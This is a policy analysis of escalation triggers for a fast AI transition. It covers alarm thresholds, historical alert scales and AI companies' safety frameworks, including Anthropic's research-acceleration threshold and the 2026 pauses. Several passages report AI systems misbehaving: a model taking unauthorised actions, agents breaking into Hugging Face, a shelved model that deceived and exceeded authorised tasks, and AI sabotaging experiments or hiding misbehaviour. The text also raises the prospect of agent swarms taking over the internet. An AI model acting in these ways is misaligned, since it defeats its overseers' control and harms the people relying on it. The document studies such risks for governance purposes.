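Acting earlier has its own problems. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. When a technology is new, people can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, so many people depend on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that language models may be impossible to remove from secondary schools even if it becomes clear that students learn less with them.

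Bengio and colleagues describe a related *evidence dilemma*. AI improves rapidly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it answers, so these rules may miss some capable systems.

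British emergency planning has made both mistakes. Mengesha and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, even though a danger might take longer than that to prepare for.

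Plans that change at agreed thresholds, like the one for the Thames, ease both dilemmas. Legislators can decide early who has the power to act and when they must review the rules, and set technical limits later. This works only if the later decisions are made quickly enough.

### Whether a warning event will come

Many people hope that a serious but survivable accident will settle the argument. Some advocates of an immediate halt reply that such an event may never come, or may not lead to effective action. It would have to happen early enough, shock people, and be clearly connected to AI. Governments would also have to want to restrain AI development in response, but they might instead conclude that they need more AI to defend themselves.

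An AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but investigators still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and proving that someone had help from a chatbot could be even harder. Governments would also want AI's help in developing a vaccine. A cyberattack on a power grid might be easier to trace to AI, but the obvious response would be to give defenders better AI. Armed robots might frighten people if they appeared overnight, but a gradual introduction would give the public time to get used to them.

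Suppose that an event must meet four conditions to lead to effective action, and has a 60% chance of meeting each. If the conditions are independent, it has only a 13% chance of meeting all four. Relying on one such event would be a poor plan, but with five, the odds are about even that at least one would lead to effective action. The pessimistic argument is therefore much stronger if the transition is fast, because there may not be time for five events.

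Past accidents have changed policy, sometimes quickly. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and by January 1914 the leading maritime countries had agreed on a treaty that required lifeboat places for everyone on board. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. In the summer of 1962, Americans learned that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly abroad. That October, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked before selling them.

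These are successes picked from a long history of accidents, many of which changed very little. Ships and reactors also did not become much more powerful while diplomats negotiated. If AI were progressing at four times its old rate, the five months after Chernobyl would bring as much progress as 20 months at the old rate, and the 21 months after the *Titanic* as much as seven years.

The thalidomide case is the most encouraging for AI policy, because Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress when news of the drug's harms broke. A government with a draft law and trained staff could make similar use of an AI accident, but it would still need triggers for action that don't depend on an accident.

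## Choosing the signals that move the response up or down a level

A trigger's *hit rate* is the chance that it goes off if a transition is coming, and its *false-alarm rate* is the chance that it goes off if no transition is coming.

Suppose that a signal has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Someone who thought a transition had a 20% chance before the alarm should now think the chance is

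(20% × 80%) ÷ (20% × 80% + 80% × 10%) ≈ 67%.

A sceptic who started at 2% should move only to 14% after the alarm. Out of 1,000 cases, the sceptic expects 20 real transitions, 16 of which set off the alarm, and 98 false alarms among the other 980. After the same alarm, one person is fairly confident that a transition is coming and the other is fairly confident that it isn't, and neither has made a mistake.

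A second, independent alarm of the same quality would raise the sceptic's estimate to 57%. But alarms are often not independent. Two indicators that both use one company's benchmark scores can easily be wrong together, so the second adds very little evidence.

### Setting the trigger by the cost of each mistake

If a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M, a government should escalate when the probability of a transition is above

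F ÷ (F + M).

In the four-level example, restrictions cost 0.21 years of world output. Suppose that a transition has a 25% chance of ending in a catastrophe that costs 20 years of output. Restrictions remove 15% of that risk, which is worth 0.75 years. A false alarm therefore costs 0.21 years and a miss costs the remaining 0.54, so the threshold is 28%. The same calculation gives 0.02% for watching, 0.4% for preparing and 69% for a halt. (These are four times the earlier break-even probabilities, because they refer to a transition and only one transition in four ends in catastrophe.)

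So the alarm that raises the probability from 20% to 67% justifies restrictions but not quite a halt. The sceptic, at 14% after the alarm, would stay at "prepare", which was already worthwhile before it.

A government can also choose how sensitive to make the alarm. The next table compares triggers based on the speed of AI progress relative to its past rate. The hit and false-alarm rates are invented, and the starting probability is 20%. The last three columns show the average cost of mistakes, in years of world output, if each trigger sets the response level.

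| Trigger | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Prepare | Restrict | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 95% | 40% | 37% | 0.003 | 0.073 | 0.334 |
| 2 times | 80% | 10% | 67% | 0.010 | 0.038 | 0.101 |
| 3 times | 50% | 1% | 93% | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.055 |

The best trigger is a reading of 1.5 for preparing, 2 for restrictions and 3 for a halt. Levels where a false alarm does little harm should trigger early, while more disruptive levels should wait for stronger evidence, even though waiting means missing more real transitions. The sceptic would accept the same trigger for preparing, but would wait for a reading of 3 before restricting anything and would not order a halt on this evidence.

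Real readings are much less precise than this. METR's range for Anthropic, from 1.3 to 3, covers all three triggers.

Checking a signal repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If officials check a signal every quarter, and each check has an independent 10% chance of a false alarm, they have a 34% chance of at least one false alarm within a year and an 88% chance within five. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate for any given pair of readings to 1%. But it would also cut the hit rate to 64% and delay the response by three months, which may be too long in a fast transition.

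We can't measure a trigger's hit rate for an event that has never happened, but we can estimate its false-alarm rate by applying it to past data. The results are not very comforting. At OpenAI, a trigger of 2 would probably have given a false alarm in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models.

### What each indicator measures and how it fails

| Indicator | What it measures | When it moves | Main weakness |
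|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | What AI could do in research | Early | Tests saturate and leave out messy work |
| Share of research done by AI | How much work companies have handed over | During the change | Can rise a lot without faster progress |
| Speed of progress against a past baseline | Whether models are improving faster | During the change | Doesn't show the cause |
| Computing power | Resources for research and training | Early | Misses better algorithms |
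| Economic growth | Effects on the whole economy | Late | Has many other causes |
| Incidents | Whether AI is already evading control | Unpredictably | Depends on somebody noticing |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for the automation of AI research and its effects. It recommends using several together, since each has blind spots. For example, it would be worrying if AI played a growing part in major decisions, such as launching a training run, while reviewers found more defects in AI-generated work.

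Companies already run **capability tests**, which can show that AI is able to do a kind of research before anyone relies on it. But a test is useless as a trigger once models reach its maximum score. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, so those tests could no longer distinguish a slightly better model from a vastly better one. Test questions can also leak into the training data, which makes a model look more capable than it is.

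In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) add that these tests show only the minimum a model can do, and can miss a model that is weak in most areas but dangerous in one. They prefer triggers based on the likelihood and severity of harm, as in nuclear safety and aviation, though they concede that loss of control over AI is very hard to quantify.

One simple measure of how much research AI is doing is the share of a company's research budget spent on computing power. Companies already have the figures, but the share could also rise because chips became more expensive. Another measure is how much computing power a company gives its own AI agents compared with how much it gives its customers. The number of human researchers is less helpful, because people may become more valuable while AI still can't do some essential task, so a company close to full automation might still be hiring.

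Chan and colleagues warn that automating the last bottleneck could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics used to track automation. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people take as long as before to do theirs. Going from 90% automated to 95% then doubles the pace, and going from 95% to 99% multiplies it by five. A trigger should therefore track the share of work that people still do, because a fall from 5% to 1% is easier to recognise as a big change than a rise from 95% to 99%.

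**Computing power** can be an early signal. A large training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware, so officials could hear about it well before the model exists. But a limit based only on computing power becomes outdated as algorithms improve.

**Incidents.** Chan and colleagues suggest counting attempts by AI systems to subvert real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. A rising count could mean that the systems are becoming more dangerous or that the company has become better at catching these attempts. A single serious incident, such as an escape, should still be enough to raise the level.

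Makrehchi proposes five tests for whether AI has left the normal pattern of technological change:

- Do simple scaling trends still predict how well models perform?
- Are AI systems materially improving their own training without human oversight?
- Do audits and incident reports still reduce harm, or is harm growing faster than oversight?
- Do computing power, energy and data still limit progress?
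- Do workers, schools and courts adapt within years, or do events overwhelm them within months?

These are sensible questions, but they have no numerical thresholds, and some would be answered too late. By the time courts and schools are overwhelmed, the transition will be well under way. The trend test could also miss a transition, because a feedback loop might speed up along a smooth, predictable curve. The question about oversight is probably the most useful, since it concerns danger and most of the other indicators concern speed.

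Using any of these indicators as a trigger changes the incentives of the people who report it. AI companies now have good reason to publicise high scores, but if a score of 3 brought restrictions, they would have reason to report 2.9. They might do this without lying, by reclassifying some work or postponing a test. Chan and colleagues think companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations check or collect the figures. Using indicators that are difficult to lower at the same time also helps, because a company that concealed its use of AI systems as researchers would also have to account for the chips they ran on.

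### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Government statisticians already publish economic data, which AI companies would find much harder to manipulate. Nordhaus (2021) uses such data in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* to look for signs that growth is about to accelerate sharply. He defines the singularity as the point when economic growth passes 20% a year.

In his model, the economy uses labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software. If businesses can easily replace labour with information capital, its share of the economy keeps rising. Since information capital also helps produce more of itself, growth keeps accelerating. In one simulation, information capital improves by 10% a year and growth goes "off the charts" after about 70 years. If businesses can't replace labour so easily, slow-growing labour holds the economy back and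 growth settles down.

This gives six tests on the production side. A seventh asks whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices are falling fastest. The working version of the paper applies them to American data up to about 2014:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Are consumers shifting towards fast-improving goods? | No |
| Is productivity growth accelerating? | No, it averaged 1.3% a year with a slight decline |
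| Is capital's share of income rising? | Yes |
| Are prices of capital goods falling faster? | No |
| Is capital growing rapidly relative to output? | No |
| Is information capital a rising share of all capital? | Yes |
| Is wage growth accelerating? | No |

Even the two positive results imply that the singularity is about a century away. Capital's share of income had been rising by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate, it would reach 80%, the point where rapid growth becomes obvious in the simulation, around 2100.

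These results are weak evidence about the present, because the data end before modern language models existed. The extrapolation also extends a straight line, although the theory under test predicts a curve that bends upwards, and newer data wouldn't fix that. An intelligence explosion could happen inside one company before it visibly affected national income, so a government that waited for a positive result on all seven tests would act far too late.

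The tests are better suited to confirming that a transition has spread through the economy. A measure similar to Nordhaus's test of capital's share can be applied to a single laboratory: the share of its research budget spent on computing power. This should change years before capital's share across the economy does.

### The Torino scale and asteroid 2024 YR4

NASA's *Torino Scale* is a trigger system that rates possible asteroid impacts from 0 to 10 by combining their probability with the damage they could do. A 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area is level 3, and a 1% chance of regional devastation is level 4. Levels 8 to 10 are for collisions that are certain to happen. The rating doesn't depend on how much time remains, though the advice for some levels does.

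In January 2025 the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4, between 40 and 90 metres wide, would hit the Earth in December 2032 passed 1%. That put the asteroid at level 3 and led the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) to issue its first threat notification, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026). The estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA has recorded for an object of this size or larger, according to its *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). It fell to 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after, and 0.004% by 24 February.

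ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and collapse as the expected pattern. Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long that includes the Earth. The chance of a hit is 1%. Better observations shorten the line to 33 Earths, and if the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. Then another observation shortens the line to exclude the Earth, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

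At 3.1%, about 97 alerts in 100 should turn out to be harmless. Astronomers can accept so many false alarms because the first response requires little beyond notifications and more telescope time.

The original 1999 asteroid impact scale described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", and critics told its creator, Richard Binzel, that it was frightening people. According to MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, astronomers kept the calculations but changed the wording to "meriting attention by astronomers" and added that further observations would most likely reduce the level to 0. An AI framework could likewise state in advance that most alarms at its lower levels will probably be false.

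But AI forecasters have no equivalent of orbital mechanics. Three centres calculated the asteroid's impact probability from a shared pool of observations, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) gives one figure from all of them. Three groups of AI forecasters probably would not agree within a factor of ten. A company may also change its behaviour because it is being measured, which is not a problem when tracking an asteroid.

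### The pandemic phases of 2009

In 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) used a six-phase influenza scale that measured only how far a new virus had spread. The WHO declared phase 6, a pandemic, on 11 June, when swine flu had infected nearly 30,000 people in 74 countries and killed 144, according to Huang (2010).

The alarm was correct in that the virus did spread around the world. But most people who caught it recovered without treatment, and governments had spent years preparing for a bird flu that killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. An independent review, WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), criticised the lack of a consistent measure of severity. It also found that the scale had more phases than distinct responses, so moving up a phase did not always change the response.

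The speed of AI progress could mislead governments in the same way. A reading of 3 shows that progress is fast, but not whether the systems are safe. Governments that relied on speed alone could halt a rapid but well-controlled transition, or stay at "watch" while people lost control of a slower one.

WHO made things worse through secrecy. In May 2009, its staff removed the phrase "enormous numbers of deaths and illness" from a web page's description of pandemics without explanation. WHO also kept the names of its emergency advisers confidential to protect them from outside pressure, which led critics to suspect that drug companies had influenced the declaration. The review found no evidence of wrongdoing. The declaration also can't have been the only reason for the spending, because according to KFF, many countries had placed large vaccine orders weeks earlier.

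WHO was also slow to revise its estimates. The risk expert Gerd Gigerenzer, quoted in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, complained that WHO still predicted 2 billion cases after a winter in which only one or two people in 1,000 were infected in Australia and New Zealand. WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, 14 months after it began. By then its director-general acknowledged that experts widely agreed the phases needed a review, according to IP-Watch's *WHO declares flu pandemic over; experts behind response to be revealed* (2010).

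### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

The United States introduced a five-colour scale for the risk of terrorism in March 2002. The levels, from lowest to highest, were green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The national level started at yellow and, over nine years, moved only between yellow and orange. The scale reached red once, in August 2006, and only for flights from Britain.

Officials had little reason to lower the alert level, because they would have taken the blame if they had moved the country to green just before an attack, but would not have lost their jobs for leaving it at yellow. Yet an alert that is always on carries no information. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so the calculation at the start of this section leaves every probability unchanged.

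The scale also let political appointees decide when to change the level, without a published threshold. Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, later wrote that cabinet colleagues pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 election, and that he wondered whether politics was the reason. In 2011 the government replaced the colours with alerts that describe a particular threat and expire on a set date unless officials extend them.

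### Who decides, what the public sees and how a level ends

It is safer if the people who measure the risk don't also order the response. Astronomers calculate the odds of an asteroid impact, but governments would decide whether to evacuate a city. For AI, an independent technical body could publish the reading, and even a low reading could start the cheap measures automatically. Restrictions or a halt need a decision by people accountable to voters, because that decision involves a judgement about how much risk to accept. Caputo and colleagues point out that, without regulation, AI companies are making that judgement themselves.

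The thresholds, the latest reading and the names of the people who assess it should normally be public. Companies have a better case for keeping the underlying data confidential, since details of how they use computing power could help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. But those totals could hide a high reading at a single company. If one of five companies has a reading of 4 and the others are at 1, the average is only 1.6. The published figures should therefore include the highest reading, even if they don't name the company.

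A framework also needs rules for lowering the level that are as definite as its rules for raising it. On the Torino scale, an asteroid like 2024 YR4 drops to level 1 when its impact probability falls below 1%, and to level 0 below 1 in 1,000, according to Live Science's *'That's Zero Folks!'*. IAWN kept monitoring after the probability fell below 1% to confirm the drop, and closed the alert within days.

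The earlier arithmetic suggests that two independent quiet readings would be enough to lift the restrictions, while preparations would continue. After an alarm has raised the probability of a transition from 20% to 67%, the first quiet reading lowers it to 31%, which is still slightly above the 28% threshold for restrictions. The second lowers it to 9%.

Being able to step down quickly also makes it reasonable to step up sooner. If officials could recognise a false alarm and lift the restrictions a third of the way through, the lost output would be 0.07 years' worth instead of 0.21. The threshold for restrictions would fall from 28% to about 11%, and even the sceptic, whose estimate is 14%, would support them.

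A cap on AI progress complicates these calculations, because progress would look slow under the cap whether or not the alarm had been real. A quarter of slow progress would therefore prove very little. Officials would need other evidence, such as tests showing that companies can control their most capable systems. They could also raise the cap in small steps and check whether progress speeds up to meet it each time.

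An expiry date would keep restrictions from lasting as long as the yellow alert did, but a halt that expired outright could end when it was most needed. It would be safer for an expired halt to drop to "restrict", and for officials to need new evidence to renew either level.

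## Tiered AI frameworks in use and what happened when thresholds were reached

AI companies have had tiered frameworks since 2023. Most consist of if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt safeguards once a test finds a dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky explains in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that they also include a promise to delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get that help.

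The promise to delay could cost a company more money than any other part of its framework, and Anthropic has weakened it most.

### Three companies' thresholds for automated research

The table compares thresholds for AI that does AI research, taken from the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

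| Company and level | Threshold | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, compared with 2024 | Meet a set standard of security |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
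| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Strengthen security and make a case that the risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stronger security |
| Anthropic | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of AI | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, and outside review |

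OpenAI has the strictest rule, since only its "Critical" level requires a halt. But the part of that threshold based on speed would be met very late. If progress ran at five times the 2024 pace for four months before the condition was met, the company would already have made 20 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The other part, a superhuman research scientist, might give an earlier warning, but it depends on tests of messy work, and those tests are hard to design.

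Each company also allows itself to take fewer precautions if its competitors are less careful. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's plans depend partly on whether other companies adopt similar protections. Anthropic also makes an exception of this kind, although it previously made a stronger commitment.

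### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from September 2023, defined a series of "AI Safety Levels", each with its own safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't implement the next level's safeguards in time.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for AI research. It also stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require an argument that its models were far enough from each threshold. In March 2025, it split the research threshold into a lower one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and a higher one for AI that dramatically sped up progress.

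In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports. Anthropic argues in the policy that if one careful developer stopped, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research.

This argument has some merit, since most of the added safety goes to other people when one company stops alone. But that was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, so the rewrite suggests that a voluntary commitment is least reliable when keeping it would hurt the company.

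The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay a model that crosses the research threshold in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

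Neither rule applies if a single careless competitor is close behind, which is roughly the situation the policy describes as likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this leaves the decision to the company.

### What "dramatic acceleration" means

Anthropic's research threshold can be met in two ways, and the 2026 dispute concerns the second, a doubling in the pace of progress. The policy spells out what counts as a doubling. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Twice the pace means two years of such gains in one year, so the gain has to be

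9 × 9 = 81-fold,

not 18-fold. Doubling the productivity of researchers would not be enough either, because they also need chips for their experiments.

The new pace must be double what Anthropic would have expected, and also double the fastest pace it had sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend, if it continues, must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

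Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown, because Anthropic would then have no particular reason to expect acceleration. This applies even if AI doubles the pace of progress compared with a world without AI, as it would by keeping the pace level when it would otherwise have fallen by half.

This makes sense for a threshold meant to detect an intelligence explosion. It is less suitable for deciding how closely to watch the AI systems doing the research, because a company could hand much of its work over to them without the overall pace changing.

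### From "not yet" to "may imminently meet"

By February 2026, Anthropic's models had already saturated most of the autonomy tests it used for this threshold. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

In August, Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) described a significant speed-up of the company's own research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

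*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

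In a review published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The same day, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

In the same week, Anthropic told investors in its share-offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording may reflect legal caution as well as the company's opinion. Still, it was a change from "not yet" less than three months earlier.

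Cotra went further and argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On this reading, METR had found the doubling and attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, which is more than the policy's "plausible" standard requires.

The definition leaves room for doubt. The policy refers to Anthropic's fastest sustained pace, but METR compared the company's recent pace with its average from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Suppose the company's benchmark index rose by 15 points a year on average, but by 20 during its best three generations. A new pace of 30 points a year would be double the average but only one and a half times the best.

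The policy also requires that further acceleration seem likely, which depends on the disputed strength of the feedback loop. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the text can be read in other ways.

Anthropic could have avoided much of this argument by treating the threshold as crossed once that became plausible. With an estimate just under two and a wide margin of error, the conclusion that the threshold had not yet been crossed was only somewhat more likely to be right than wrong. Most of the measures it requires are also cheap enough to start early: security research, better records of what AI systems do inside the company, and outside review.

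In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached a threshold for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so.

After a formal crossing, if the public version of a risk report omitted important information, an outside reviewer would have had to see an almost complete version and comment publicly. METR already had extensive access, so this requirement would have changed less than it appears. The rules on delay would have applied only in the two competitive situations above, and Anthropic would have had trouble showing that it was in either.

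### The pauses that did happen

Anthropic and OpenAI did slow some of their work in 2026, but mostly for other reasons.

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) reports that critics replied that the companies could stop by themselves. Anthropic then paused the training of some unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the pause to two incidents reported that month, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

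*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for a longer slowdown for two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

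Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about how advanced AI goes wrong. Current models can teach them a lot, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
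2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The evaluators were the only measure Anthropic committed to on its own. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's share-offering documents that it would not go further unless the whole industry did (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, October 2026).

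OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). The reported problems were deception and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. The safety tests stopped the release because of how the model behaved, not how much it sped up research. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

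On 30 November Anthropic went further than Mowshowitz had expected, announcing that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and that no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also moved over 100 employees to safety work.

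The delay probably had very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks. This is presumably largely because smaller-scale research continued, so better algorithms would be ready when training began, and because other companies did not stop.

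A delay of two or three days would hardly be worth the trouble on its own. Six weeks of work on aligning the model and preventing its theft could be worth a lot more, but nobody has published an estimate of how much risk that work removed.

### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Anthropic also adopted a "speed limit". It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

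How much time would this gain? Suppose that a new model lets a company do research 1.2 times as fast as the old one did. With the new model, the work of those 14 days would have taken only 14 ÷ 1.2 = 11.7 days, so the company loses about 2.3 days. More generally, the delay is

waiting period × (1 − 1 ÷ speed gain from the new model).

| Speed gain from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
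|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The calculation is illustrative and covers one generation of models, but it suggests that the rule imposes little burden when new models barely help with research and a much greater one when each model is a big advance. This is useful because the rule automatically becomes stricter during an intelligence explosion, without anyone having to measure the speed of progress or declare an emergency.

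A company could also evade it by releasing many small upgrades and arguing that none of them is a new frontier model. Regulators would need to define a new frontier model by total improvement, and they would need evaluators inside the company to check that employees weren't using the new model early.

The waiting period is one of five principles that Amodei (2026) proposes for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and a broader requirement to pace development. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

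### Whether the thresholds changed behaviour

The clearest success is the set of safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had defined a threshold for weapons, could not rule out that the model had reached it, and added protections before release. The company could do this alone, at a price it could afford and without losing its competitive position.

The research threshold has changed what Anthropic measures and publishes. Because the company had committed to a number, METR could calculate 1.97 and dispute the words "not yet", and Cotra could argue publicly that the company had passed its own threshold. Without that number, the claim that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would have been too vague to check.

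There is much less evidence that the threshold slowed anything. The summer pause followed security incidents, OpenAI shelved its model after alignment tests, and Amodei presented the November delay as a voluntary move to a higher standard. Concern about acceleration clearly influenced Amodei, who listed it first among the reasons for pacing. The threshold may have helped focus that concern, but the policy did not require the delay.

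Before these events, Mowshowitz predicted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a company whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. He also predicted that the company would act if a model was obviously dangerous, even if it had not technically crossed a threshold. The events of autumn 2026 fit the second prediction fairly well. They don't establish the first, because Anthropic gave a sensible reason for its July revision. But the policy allows Anthropic to publish a change on the day it takes effect, which gives outsiders no time to object.

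In terms of the four-level example, company thresholds have worked at "watch" and partly at "prepare". Companies have mostly kept the "restrict" and "halt" decisions for themselves, and several now say that governments should make them.

### What governments have put in place

American companies face mostly voluntary commitments at the federal level. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord is a step towards independent measurement, but an auditor who finds that progress has tripled can't order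 a company to do anything about it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are especially relevant to an intelligence explosion, which could begin before a company released anything.

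SB 53 gives companies' promises some weight, but it lets the companies decide most of what they promise. A company that finds one of its thresholds inconvenient can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. Even if the law had applied to Anthropic's original promise to pause, Anthropic could still have dropped it.

The European Union's AI Act reaches a higher level of the scale. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then assess and reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which comes close to the legal power needed at the "restrict" level. However, the Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it offers little protection against a dangerous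 model that an American company uses only in its own research.

These laws were also written for a fairly steady pace of events. If AI progress became four times as fast, a 15-day reporting deadline would let AI advance as much as it used to in two months before officials heard about an incident.

### Plans for an emergency

Reporting rules don't cover what officials should do after a report arrives. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) divides that problem into detection, escalation, and containment. Developers and governments need to agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control, who must hear about it and how quickly, and which steps could contain the system.

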